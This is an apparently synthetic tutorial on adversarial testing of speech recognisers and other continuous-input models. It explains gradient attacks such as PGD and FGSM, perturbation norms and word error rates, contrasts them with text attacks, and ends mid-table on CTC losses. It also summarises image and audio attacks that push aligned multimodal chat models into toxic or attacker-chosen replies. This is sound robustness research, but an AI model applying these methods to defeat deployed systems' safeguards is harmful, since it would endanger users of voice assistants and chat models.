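# Adversarial testing of speech models and other continuous-input models with small signal perturbations

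## How speech models take in sound, and what an adversarial example is

Adversarial testing measures how badly a model can fail when someone makes a small, deliberate change to its input. With speech, the tester takes a recording the model handles correctly, computes a quiet signal to add to it, and checks whether the output goes wrong while people still hear the same words. The altered recording is an adversarial example, and the added signal is a perturbation, usually written δ. The same method works on images, heart traces and sensor readings, because these also reach a model as lists of numbers that can change slightly. Such inputs are called continuous, unlike text, where a word can only be replaced by another whole word.

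People run these tests partly for security reasons. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe an attacker who plays seemingly harmless audio to make a home assistant transfer money from a bank account or unlock a door. In *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022) give the example of a patient whose request for medical help is transcribed as a statement that all is well. The tests are also useful to developers who expect no attacker, because accuracy on a test set covers only the recordings in it. A model can do well on all of them yet fail on a recording that differs inaudibly from one of them. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) argue on similar grounds that developers should evaluate deep networks on adversarial examples as well as on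 the traditional metrics.

### From air pressure to a transcript

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample. Speech models usually work with 16,000 samples per second, enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, because representing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle. Audio files commonly store each sample as a 16-bit integer from −32,768 to 32,767. Ten seconds of speech is then a list of 160,000 integers. This list is the waveform, which the tester alters. Much software first divides every sample by 32,768, so the values lie between −1 and 1 and one integer step becomes about 0.00003.

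A single sample carries almost no information about which vowel or consonant someone is pronouncing, so most recognisers begin by measuring frequencies. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe how Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, does it. Software cuts the waveform into overlapping frames, each 25 milliseconds (400 samples) long, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. A Fourier transform converts each frame into a spectrum, which gives the strength of every frequency in that short stretch of sound. A bank of filters then pools neighbouring frequencies into 128 bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, following the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch:

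m = 1127 · ln(1 + f / 700)

Here f is the frequency in hertz. On this scale, the step from 500 to 1,000 hertz covers about 390 mels, while the step from 5,000 to 5,500 hertz covers only about 95. Finally, the software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, turning 480,000 samples into 3,000 frames of 128 numbers. Two convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the signal, halve the number of frames before the main network processes them.

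DeepSpeech, an older recogniser that many attack papers use, compresses the mel bands further into a few dozen numbers per frame, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. HuBERT, a more recent model, skips the hand-designed spectrum and passes the raw samples through seven convolutional layers.

Some early work altered the features and then converted them back to sound. Gong and Poellabauer (2017) explain in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* that cepstral features reduce a frame of 160 to 320 samples to between 13 and 39 numbers, losing detail that can't be recovered. The rebuilt audio therefore contains a reconstruction error as well as the intended perturbation, and the error can be larger than the perturbation. Altering the waveform directly avoids this error, provided that the tester can compute derivatives through the feature extraction. Żelasko,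 Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, had to modify one of their two recognisers to make that possible.

Recognisers fall into two families according to how their networks turn features into a transcript. A model trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gives, for every frame, a probability for each letter and for a special blank symbol. Software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that a frame-by-frame spelling such as d‑i‑i‑n‑n‑blank‑n‑e‑r‑r becomes "dinner"; without the blank, the double n would be merged into one. Many frame-by-frame spellings produce the same transcript, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Given the audio, the model treats the letter in each frame as independent of the letters in other frames. Whisper belongs to the encoder-decoder family. Its encoder processes the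 whole recording, and its decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the audio and the tokens already written. A wrong token therefore becomes context for every later token, which cannot happen in a plain CTC model. Abdullah and colleagues point out that speaker identification shares the earlier stages with speech recognition, but it outputs a probability for each known speaker instead of a transcript.

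### Gradients for the signal

A network's output depends on its input x and its parameters, the numbers that training sets. During training, software compares the output with the correct transcript and computes a loss, a number that grows as the match gets worse. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, leaving the recordings unchanged.

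An adversarial test instead keeps the parameters fixed and varies the signal. The same algorithm, backpropagation, applies the chain rule from the loss back through the network, the mel filters and the Fourier transform to the samples. This gives one number for each sample, the rate at which the loss would rise if that sample rose. For a ten-second recording, a single backward pass computes all 160,000 numbers. This is a white-box test because the tester needs the model's parameters, which developers have for their own models.

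For a small perturbation the gradient predicts the new loss. If gᵢ is its entry for sample i, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

If no sample may move by more than ε, the sum is largest when every sample moves by the full ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. With three samples, a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, the best choice is δ = (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), which raises the predicted loss by 0.008. Cisse and colleagues derive the general rule, the fast gradient sign method, in this way. The prediction is reliable only close to the original recording, so stronger searches take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

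### A definition, and where it came from

Let f be the model, x a recording and y the correct output. A perturbed recording x + δ is an adversarial example if f is right (or nearly right) on x and wrong on x + δ, if the size of δ stays within a limit ε, and if people would still judge x + δ to be y. A search for one can take either of two mathematical forms. Cisse and colleagues fix the size and look for the most damage:

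maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for some measure of size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fix the damage and look for the smallest size:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

In this second formula, t is a wrong output the tester chose in advance, so the search is targeted. An untargeted search accepts any wrong output. Both versions also require x + δ to stay within the range of values the file format can hold. Fixing the perturbation's size gives a failure rate at that limit, while fixing the required error gives the smallest perturbation the search found for each recording. The standard of success in targeted speech tests can be strict. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) counts an attempt as successful only if the transcript matches the chosen phrase exactly.

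Neither formula includes the condition about human judgement. The limit on size is an imperfect substitute for it. If δ is loud enough that listeners hear another word, and the model transcribes that word, the model has made no mistake.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2013 made an image classifier label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" by altering them imperceptibly. A year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) highlighted the Szegedy group's finding that one altered image often misleads several differently built classifiers. Some work on music followed, and work on speech came later. In July 2017 Cisse and colleagues raised a speech recogniser's error rate with untargeted perturbations, but when they aimed for particular sentences, they got close only if the target sounded like the original. That November Gong and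 Poellabauer perturbed raw waveforms to mislead models that judge how a person speaks rather than what the person says. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner succeeded in targeting full sentences, making DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as whatever phrase they chose.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Papers on audio use at least four measures of size, and the differences between them matter more than one might expect.

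The peak norm, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single sample, regardless of how many samples change by that much. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It reflects the total energy of the perturbation, so it grows with the length of the recording. Dividing it by the square root of the number of samples gives the root-mean-square (RMS) level, a kind of average that does not depend on length.

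The other two measures compare the perturbation with the speech, on the logarithmic decibel scale, where a factor of ten in amplitude is 20 decibels (dB). The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses the L2 norms. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) defines it as

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

so that a higher figure means a quieter perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks instead:

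dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 · log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

This relative peak level is negative whenever the perturbation peaks below the speech, and here a lower figure means a quieter perturbation.

For example, ten seconds of speech might have a peak of 10,000 on the 16-bit scale and an RMS level of 2,000, and a perturbation might add or subtract exactly 100 at every sample.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
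|---|---|---|
| Peak norm, 16-bit scale | largest change | 100 |
| Peak norm, scale from −1 to 1 | 100 / 32,768 | 0.003 |
| L2 norm, 16-bit scale | 100 × √160,000 | 40,000 |
| Relative peak level | 20 · log₁₀(100 / 10,000) | −40 dB |
| SNR | 20 · log₁₀(2,000 / 100) | about 26 dB |

The last two rows differ by 14 dB (ignoring the sign) because the loudest sample of the speech is five times its RMS level. The perturbation adds nothing to this difference because its peak and RMS level are equal. If the perturbation instead moved only one sample in a one-second recording by 100, the relative peak level would still be −40 dB, but the SNR would be about 68 dB.

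No fixed factor therefore converts one measure into another. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), the perturbations all have an SNR very close to 20 dB, yet their average peak norm ranges from 0.034 to 0.063 depending on the data used for training and testing. *TransferBreaker* (2026) sets its limit at an SNR of 27 dB, while the first attack of Carlini and Wagner (2018) has an average relative peak level of −31 dB. On the speech in the table, −31 dB would mean an SNR of 17 dB for a perturbation that stays at its peak throughout, and 29 dB for one whose peak is four times its RMS level, so the 2018 perturbations could be louder or quieter than the 2026 ones. Even two peak limits are hard to compare when the recordings differ in volume. An ε of 0.01 is −40 dB relative to speech that peaks at 1, but only about −30 dB relative to speech that peaks at 0.3.

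### Counting the errors

For the failure itself, speech researchers mostly use the word error rate (WER). Software aligns the model's transcript with a reference transcript, using the fewest edits that turn one into the other, and computes

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion on a 13-word telephone utterance, giving a word error rate (WER) of 76.9%. Researchers usually standardise spelling and contractions before counting errors, so that "I'm" in place of "I am" is not counted as a mistake. WER weights all words equally, so dropping "not" raises it as much as dropping "of".

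The word error rate counts insertions, so it can exceed 100%, and under attack it often does. Żelasko and colleagues measured 111.5% for DeepSpeech 2 at a peak limit of 0.1. Their highest figure was 485.7%, for an encoder-decoder model under a single-step attack at a limit of 0.2. Substitutions and deletions together cannot outnumber the words in the reference, so roughly four fifths or more of the errors in that case must have been insertions.

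The choice of reference also matters, because a tester who measures error only against the true words can't tell whether an attack produced the attacker's phrase or just ruined the transcript. Żelasko and colleagues report WER on unaltered recordings, and under attack they report it against both what the speaker said and the phrase the attacker wanted. In their strongest targeted attack, DeepSpeech 2 scored 102.4% against the true words and 5.1% against the attacker's phrase, so the attack had replaced the true transcript with the chosen one. Their simpler attacks also ruined transcripts at higher perturbation limits, but WER against the attacker's phrase stayed near 100%.

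### Worst-case noise and random noise

Developers have long tested recognisers with added noise. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared random noise with an adversarial search on 1,000 recordings of people reading aloud. They scaled each recording to peak at 1. For the random noise, they drew every sample of δ uniformly between −ε and ε. For the adversarial search, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and pulls δ back inside the same limit after each one. They tested the base versions of Whisper and of wav2vec 2.0, a relative of HuBERT. On the clean recordings, Whisper had an error rate of 5.25% and wav2vec 2.0 had one of 3.94%.

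| Peak limit ε | Whisper WER, random | Whisper WER, PGD | wav2vec 2.0 WER, random | wav2vec 2.0 WER, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% |
| 0.01 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% |

Random noise barely changes either model's error rate. With PGD at ε = 0.01, Whisper makes about four errors for every five words.

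The comparison is not quite even because, as the previous table illustrates, an adversarial perturbation can carry up to 4.8 dB more energy than uniform noise with the same peak. Gradient steps tend to push many samples all the way to the limit, whereas uniform noise has an RMS level of only about 0.58 ε. But energy does not explain the difference in results. Uniform noise at ε = 0.02 has more energy than any perturbation with a peak of 0.01 can have, yet it leaves Whisper at 6.14%, compared with 82.09% for PGD at 0.01.

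Small changes to many samples can have a large combined effect if the direction of each change is chosen to suit the model. Gong and Poellabauer give a simplified account with a single neuron that multiplies each of n samples by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m and every sample moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum shifts by εmn. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and for weights of similar size the typical shift is only about εm√n. With 160,000 samples, the first shift is about 400 times the second. Real networks are not linear, so this factor is only illustrative, but it helps explain how changes that are negligible at any one sample can add up to a large effect on the output.

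A noise test estimates how a model copes with disturbances that don't depend on the model, such as hiss or a poor line. An adversarial test searches for the worst recording within a given distance of the original, which random sampling would be very unlikely to find. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same difference with images of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while perturbations roughly one sixteenth as strong, computed for that classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

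## Why a continuous signal is easier to search than text

A gradient search on sound relies on two properties that text lacks. A small step along the gradient turns a waveform into another waveform that can be played and transcribed, and the size of that step has an obvious measure. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) and *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) give the same two reasons why search methods from images and speech do not carry over directly to language.

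A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and backpropagation can compute a gradient entry for every one of them. A gradient step that moves an audio sample from 1,000 to 1,003 produces another valid sample, but if a step moves an embedding from (0.30, −0.20) to (0.31, −0.19), the table almost certainly contains no token with that embedding, so nobody could type the altered input. Belinkov and Glass describe an early workaround that moves the embedding and then substitutes the nearest word in a dictionary. After a small step, the nearest word is usually the original one, and a step long enough to reach another word may leave the region where the gradient is reliable.

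A tester can enforce a peak limit on a waveform by clipping each sample. The usual counterpart for text is a limit on the number of edits, but as Guo and colleagues point out, inserting "not" is a single edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A paraphrase can replace most of the words and keep the meaning. A perturbation's peak amplitude is only a rough guide to what people hear, but a tester can always scale the perturbation down until nobody hears it. The smallest possible change to a text is one character or one token, and a reader may notice even that.

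### What alignment with the gradient gains

Five seconds of speech is a list of n = 80,000 samples. Under the linear approximation, the most damaging perturbation within a peak limit moves every sample by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, and the loss then rises by

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

If the signs are random instead, the average change is zero. The variance is ε² times the sum of the squared entries, and the typical (root-mean-square) change is therefore

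ε · √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

The ratio of these two expressions is the tester's gain from knowing the gradient. If the gradient entries follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, their average absolute value is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. The first sum is then close to 0.8sn, and the square root in the second expression is close to s√n. The ratio is √(2n/π), which is about 226 for 80,000 samples.

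The ratio can be large even when the Gaussian assumption fails. It cannot exceed √n, or 283, which it reaches when all entries of the gradient have the same absolute value. It falls when a few samples dominate the gradient. If nine tenths of the entries were zero, perhaps because the recording is mostly silence, the ratio would still be about 71.

Trying many random perturbations does not match the effect of an aligned one. In the Gaussian case, the chance that one set of random signs produces even a tenth of the aligned effect is below 1 in 10¹¹⁰, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms.

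Theorists have proved a similar result for linear classifiers, in terms of the perturbation needed to change a decision. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be larger than the worst-case perturbation to change the decision, by a factor that grows as √n, where n is the number of components in the input. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers, with bounds that depend on how sharply the boundary between two classes curves. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an explicit perturbation for the linear case. If the classifier has weights w₁, …, wₙ and gives an input x the score S, moving each component of x by 2|S| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) in the right direction turns S into −S. Adding components with weights of similar size increases the denominator, so if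 the score stays the same, each component needs to change less.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows that random noise has little in common with noise aligned with the model's gradient. A normally trained image network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. Training on digits altered this way reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum change per pixel hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% for noise with random signs and 90.4% for uniform noise.

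Developers usually start training with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs, so a model with twice as many inputs is not necessarily twice as fragile. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grows only as the square root of the number of inputs.

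Recent evidence suggests that the effect of dimension persists after training. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the same images at several resolutions. As resolution rose, the distortion needed for a given success rate fell, and so did the extra distortion needed to reach a chosen wrong label. They do not claim to know why. Many theorems that predict such an effect assume that each class of images spreads fairly evenly through the space of possible inputs, but the team found that real classes occupy a shrinking part of that space as resolution increases. The closest equivalent in speech would be a higher sampling rate, since a longer recording usually has more words as well as more samples.

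### Searching over words

There are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Replacing one token in a given sequence produces about a million candidates (20 positions times 49,999 alternatives), and replacing two produces about 475 billion.

These numbers cannot fully explain why text is hard to search, though they are often given as the reason. Choosing up or down for each of 80,000 samples gives 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ sign patterns, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸². For a linear loss, a single backward pass still finds the best pattern, because each sample's best sign depends only on its own gradient entry.

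The linear version of the text problem is easy too. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that a tester can solve it in polynomial time. Let e(old) and e(new) be the embeddings of the present token and its replacement, and let g be the gradient at that position. The predicted change in the loss is

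(e(new) − e(old)) · g

The tester ranks the replacements by this number and takes the best at as many positions as the limit allows. Without the linear approximation, finding the best combination is NP-hard, which Lei and colleagues prove even for some convex classifiers. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

So the quality of the linear approximation matters a great deal, and for words it is often poor. Its error grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, and Lei and colleagues note that even synonyms can have embeddings that lie far apart. If a step on a waveform overshoots, the tester can halve it, which isn't possible when replacing a word.

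One of the two main ways to search text is to use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. The software scores all million single replacements with one backward pass and a matrix multiplication, runs the model on the most promising few hundred, keeps the best and repeats. In a variant, Lei and colleagues pick the positions with the largest gradients and try combinations of replacements there. They also prove that a greedy search, which always takes the best next replacement, reaches at least 63% of the best achievable value if replacements have diminishing returns. This condition holds for two simplified kinds of network, but there is no general proof for larger ones. Using gradients to make the shortlist can also lower the success rate. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind an input filter and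 succeeded on 88.0% of prompts without token gradients and 42.7% with them.

The other way is to make the problem continuous for as long as the search lasts. Guo and colleagues give every position a row of adjustable numbers θ, one for each token j in the vocabulary, and turn the row into weights that add up to 1:

πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + γⱼ) / T) / Σₖ exp((θₖ + γₖ) / T)

The γ terms are random draws from a Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on one token, which the random terms select with the probability that θ assigns to it. The model receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings instead of a single embedding. This average varies smoothly with θ, so ordinary gradient descent works. After the search, the software draws real tokens from the final probabilities and tests up to 100 of the resulting sentences, stopping when one makes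 the model fail. This method cut the accuracy of a news article classifier built on the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%.

The search runs on mixtures of words that no one could write, so a mixture that fools the model may yield sentences that don't fool it. The search also has a million numbers to adjust for 20 tokens, compared with 80,000 for five seconds of sound. It can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them. Models split raw text into tokens themselves, so the token sequence can change when the tester writes it out as text. For example, "jui" plus "cy" becomes "juicy", which the model may then split as "juic" plus "y". Guo and colleagues found such differences in about 2% of tokens and measured all their results after splitting the text again.

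They also needed a substitute for a size limit, so they added two penalties to the loss, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for text whose meaning differs from the original, according to a learned similarity score. One of their published successes shows the weakness of such scores. The model had to judge how a statement about limits on pesticides in water related to a second sentence. When the search changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" in the second sentence, the model's answer went from contradiction to entailment. This one-word edit arguably changes the right answer, in which case the model made no mistake.

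### Attacks through text and through signals

Models that accept several kinds of input allow a more direct comparison. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to make chat models produce toxic phrases that their training discouraged. They attacked Vicuna, a language model, with two text searches that could change up to 30 tokens. ARCA, which works token by token, succeeded in 6% to 8% of cases, depending on the tokens' position, and the relaxation method of Guo and colleagues succeeded in 0% to 1%. Their image attacks on multimodal models succeeded in 100% of cases. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, contains Vicuna with its parameters unchanged.

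In Mini GPT-4, a vision network converts the image into vectors and feeds them to the language model, Vicuna, as if they were token embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any entry in the vocabulary, so an image can put the language model into states that no typed sentence would produce.

The comparison was uneven because the image searches started from random pixels and had practically no size limit, while the text searches could change only 30 tokens. But a further test showed that the text searches failed to find solutions that existed. Carlini and colleagues used brute force on GPT-2, a small language model, to build problems with at least one known solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and the relaxation method 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, the figures rose to only 30.6% and 9.5%. The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that the model was robust.

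The more recent *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes audio. It tests attacks on models that place text, images and sound in a shared space, where an item lies close to descriptions that fit it. The paper compares an existing method, which pulls an altered item towards one description, with a new one it proposes, which pulls the item towards several wordings of the same idea. It tests both methods on wordings that the search did not use.

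| Input altered | Task | Success, one description | Success, several wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Classification | 26.0% | 37.3% |
| Audio | Classification | 100% | 100% |
| Text | Retrieval | 10.7% | 24.3% |
| Audio | Retrieval | 0.3% | 65.3% |

Audio was easier in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the 0.3% came from a gradient search on a continuous signal. The gradient was of little use there because the loss targeted only one description, so the search found perturbations that did not work for other wordings of the query.

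The table does not isolate the effect of continuity either. Zhang and colleagues used different datasets for text and audio, and the limits on the changes (10% of tokens for text and a peak of 0.01 for audio) can't be compared directly. Their text attack, BERT-Attack, also doesn't use gradients, so the audio attack had better information as well as an easier space to search.

Their image results suggest that the gradient greatly reduces the computation a search needs, though a search can make progress without it. The new method attacked ImageBind, one of the shared-space models, on ImageNet photographs and succeeded in 94.2% of cases with 100 gradient steps. A search that used only the model's outputs succeeded in 34.8% of cases after 10,000 queries and 64.3% after 20,000, even though it was allowed to change each pixel by twice as much.

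Success on audio also varies widely between set-ups. In *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a single audio perturbation, shared by many clips, changed 96.0% of a video model's originally correct answers on one set of questions and 13.8% on another, about musical performances. A perturbation computed from the music clips themselves changed 89.1% of the answers on the second set, so much of the gap probably came from the mismatch between the two sets.

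Text is also vulnerable to attack. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares attacks that supply misleading content openly, rather than hiding it in a small perturbation. On questions about what a video showed, misleading text changed the answer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to the attacker's choice in 58.7% of cases, compared with 50.3% for misleading writing in the picture and 24.3% for misleading speech. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, on another benchmark, writing in the picture worked best. A tester can find a small adversarial change more easily in a signal than in text, but a model may still be misled more often by typed words than by spoken ones.

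### Rounding

Digital audio is not strictly continuous, since a 16-bit file stores each sample as a whole number, but this hardly matters in practice. A peak limit of 0.0015 of full scale, which is near the strict end of what speech researchers use, lets a sample move by about 49 steps in either direction. If the search pushes a sample to the limit, rounding down to 49 whole steps reduces the predicted effect by about 0.3%. For samples that stop short of the limit, the rounding error is at most half a step, or about 1% of the limit. A tester should still save the file, load it again and score the reloaded version.

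Images have coarser steps than audio. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a well-known example in which a perturbation of ε = 0.007, which corresponds to one step of an 8-bit image, still changed the classifier's output. Rounding would defeat a search completely only if every change were smaller than half a step. For 16-bit audio, the peak change would have to be below about 0.000015, a hundredth of the limit above.

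Text is difficult to search because tokens with neighbouring numbers, such as 4,000 and 4,001, may have nothing to do with each other. Audio samples are also whole numbers, but two neighbouring sample values sound the same and have nearly the same effect on a model.

### Models that turn sound into codes

Newer spoken-dialogue models raise a more serious problem, because they convert sound into something much like a vocabulary. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) tests a system built like Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The system's encoder turns 24,000 sound samples per second into 12.5 frames per second, each a vector of 512 numbers that represents 1,920 samples.

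A quantiser then replaces each frame with eight codes, using eight codebooks that each list 2,048 vectors. It finds the vector in the first codebook nearest to the frame, records that vector's position in the list as the first code, and subtracts the vector from the frame. It repeats these steps on the remainder with each of the other codebooks in turn. The dialogue model receives only these codes, about 500 for five seconds of speech.

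Choosing the nearest vector blocks the gradient. If a codebook contains only the numbers 0 and 1, encoder outputs of 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0, so the slope there is zero. At 0.50 the result jumps to 1, and the slope is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies slopes together, so a zero slope at the quantiser makes the gradient zero for every sample of the waveform, even if a slightly larger change to the sound would alter the codes.

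The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The software uses the quantiser as it is on the forward pass, but on the backward pass treats it as if it copied its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. In the example, suppose the loss would improve if the quantiser's output rose. The estimator passes this direction back to z, and three steps of 0.04 take z from 0.40 to 0.52, which switches the code from 0 to 1. The loss stays the same for the first two steps and jumps at the third.

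This gradient is wrong almost everywhere, since the true slope is zero, but it can still point in the right direction over a longer distance. It can also point the wrong way, because with vectors of 512 numbers, the first boundary that z crosses may belong to a code that makes the loss worse. The tester therefore has to measure the loss with the real quantiser after each step and keep the best perturbation found.

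Shamsaie and Modarressi used this estimator in white-box attacks and kept the perturbation quiet enough that the speech should mask it. The codes alone offered little protection. Without a defence, the system gave the kind of response the researchers had chosen in 91.7% of trials and fell silent when they intended it to in 88.4%.

One reason is that the tester still alters the waveform, so every step produces a playable recording and the limit on the size of the perturbation remains meaningful. Someone who edited the codes directly would face the same problem as someone editing text. Five seconds of speech would allow about a million single replacements (500 positions times 2,047 alternatives), and no simple rule would predict how different each one would sound.

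When backpropagation is unavailable, for example because the tester can only run the model, it is possible to estimate the gradient from outputs. Abdullah and colleagues note that such estimates are accurate enough to find adversarial examples. The simplest method nudges one sample at a time and records how the loss changes, which takes 80,000 runs for five seconds of speech. With a quantiser in the way, most of these nudges would change nothing. A more practical method nudges all samples at once in random directions:

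ĝ = average over k of [L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ)] / (2σ) · uₖ

Each uₖ is a list of 80,000 random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, and σ sets the size of the nudge. If σ is large enough to change some of the codes, the differences are no longer all zero. Their average approximates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which has slopes where the original loss has jumps.

This estimate is less accurate than the true gradient. For a linear loss, N pairs of runs and a signal of n samples, a step along the estimate changes the loss by about √(N / (N + n)) times as much as a step of equal energy along the true gradient. With 1,000 pairs and 80,000 samples, that is 11%, which is about 31 times the typical effect of a step in a random direction. The estimate takes 2,000 runs of the model, whereas the straight-through estimator needs one forward and one backward pass. Anyone testing a recogniser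 that has an audio codec in front of it as a defence must choose between the same two methods.

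## Choosing the failure to look for and writing it as a loss

A gradient search needs a loss, so the tester first has to decide what counts as a failure. A complete claim includes what the attacker has access to, which recordings the test covers and which outputs count as failures. For example, a tester might claim that an attacker who has the model's parameters and can add a signal with a peak of 0.002 to a stored file can push the word error rate above 50% on at least half of 200 recordings that the model now transcribes perfectly. A claim that the model "is vulnerable to adversarial noise" could mean this or something much weaker.

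Carlini and Wagner state all three parts. Their tester knows everything about DeepSpeech and feeds it the altered file directly, without playing it through a loudspeaker. They use the first 100 recordings in a public test set and pair each with ten wrong transcripts picked at random. Only an exact match counts as a success. They excluded transcripts that were too long for the recording, because DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame and 50 frames per second, so two seconds of sound cannot yield more than 100 characters.

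The choice of target phrases also limits the claim. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tried to make Whisper transcribe 17 recordings as the same sentence, a command to open a website. Each recording therefore accounts for 5.9 percentage points of the success rate, and the result may not hold for other target sentences. The claim also depends on whether the tester knows the recording in advance. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, point out that their perturbations, each computed for one recording, would not help an attacker disrupt live speech unless the attacker knew the words beforehand or could delay the signal.

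### Untargeted, targeted and silencing goals

A successful untargeted search shows that a model can be accurate on one recording and wrong on another very close to it. Carlini and Wagner consider such searches uninteresting for speech, since misspelling one word of a transcript does little for an attacker. They are more useful to a developer who wants to know how far to trust the transcripts, provided that the score reflects how much of the transcript is wrong.

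A successful targeted search shows that someone could control the model's output. A failed search shows much less, because a model that can't be made to output a particular sentence may still be made to output gibberish. Olivier and Raj found that the multilingual versions of Whisper were somewhat harder to force into outputting their chosen sentence than a conventional recogniser was, but that Whisper was no more robust to untargeted attacks than a conventional model of similar size.

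To silence a recogniser, the tester makes an empty transcript the target. Carlini and Wagner found this easier than producing a chosen phrase. It took perturbations with relative peak levels below −45 dB, compared with an average of −31 dB for their first attack on chosen phrases. Removing speech requires no new sounds. They suggest that the ease of silencing also explains why longer recordings are easier to turn into a given phrase, because the attack can silence unneeded sounds and keep a subsequence close to the target. An empty transcript has a WER of exactly 100%, because every word is deleted, but gibberish can have the same WER, so a tester should also report how many transcripts were empty.

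The failure can also be a wrong decision that the model makes before it produces its output. Multilingual Whisper models guess the language before they transcribe, and Olivier and Raj searched for perturbations that changed this guess. Their loss did not include the transcript, but the WER on Armenian and Lithuanian speech still rose above 100%, and the output mostly mixed the true language with the false one. Testers of chat models that accept sound also look for harmful replies, and they then have to specify who judges whether a reply is harmful.

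### Losses for frame-by-frame recognisers

The CTC loss is −ln(P), where P is the transcript's total probability over all the frame-by-frame spellings, or alignments, that reduce to it. Suppose that a recording has three frames and the alphabet has two letters:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank (–) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

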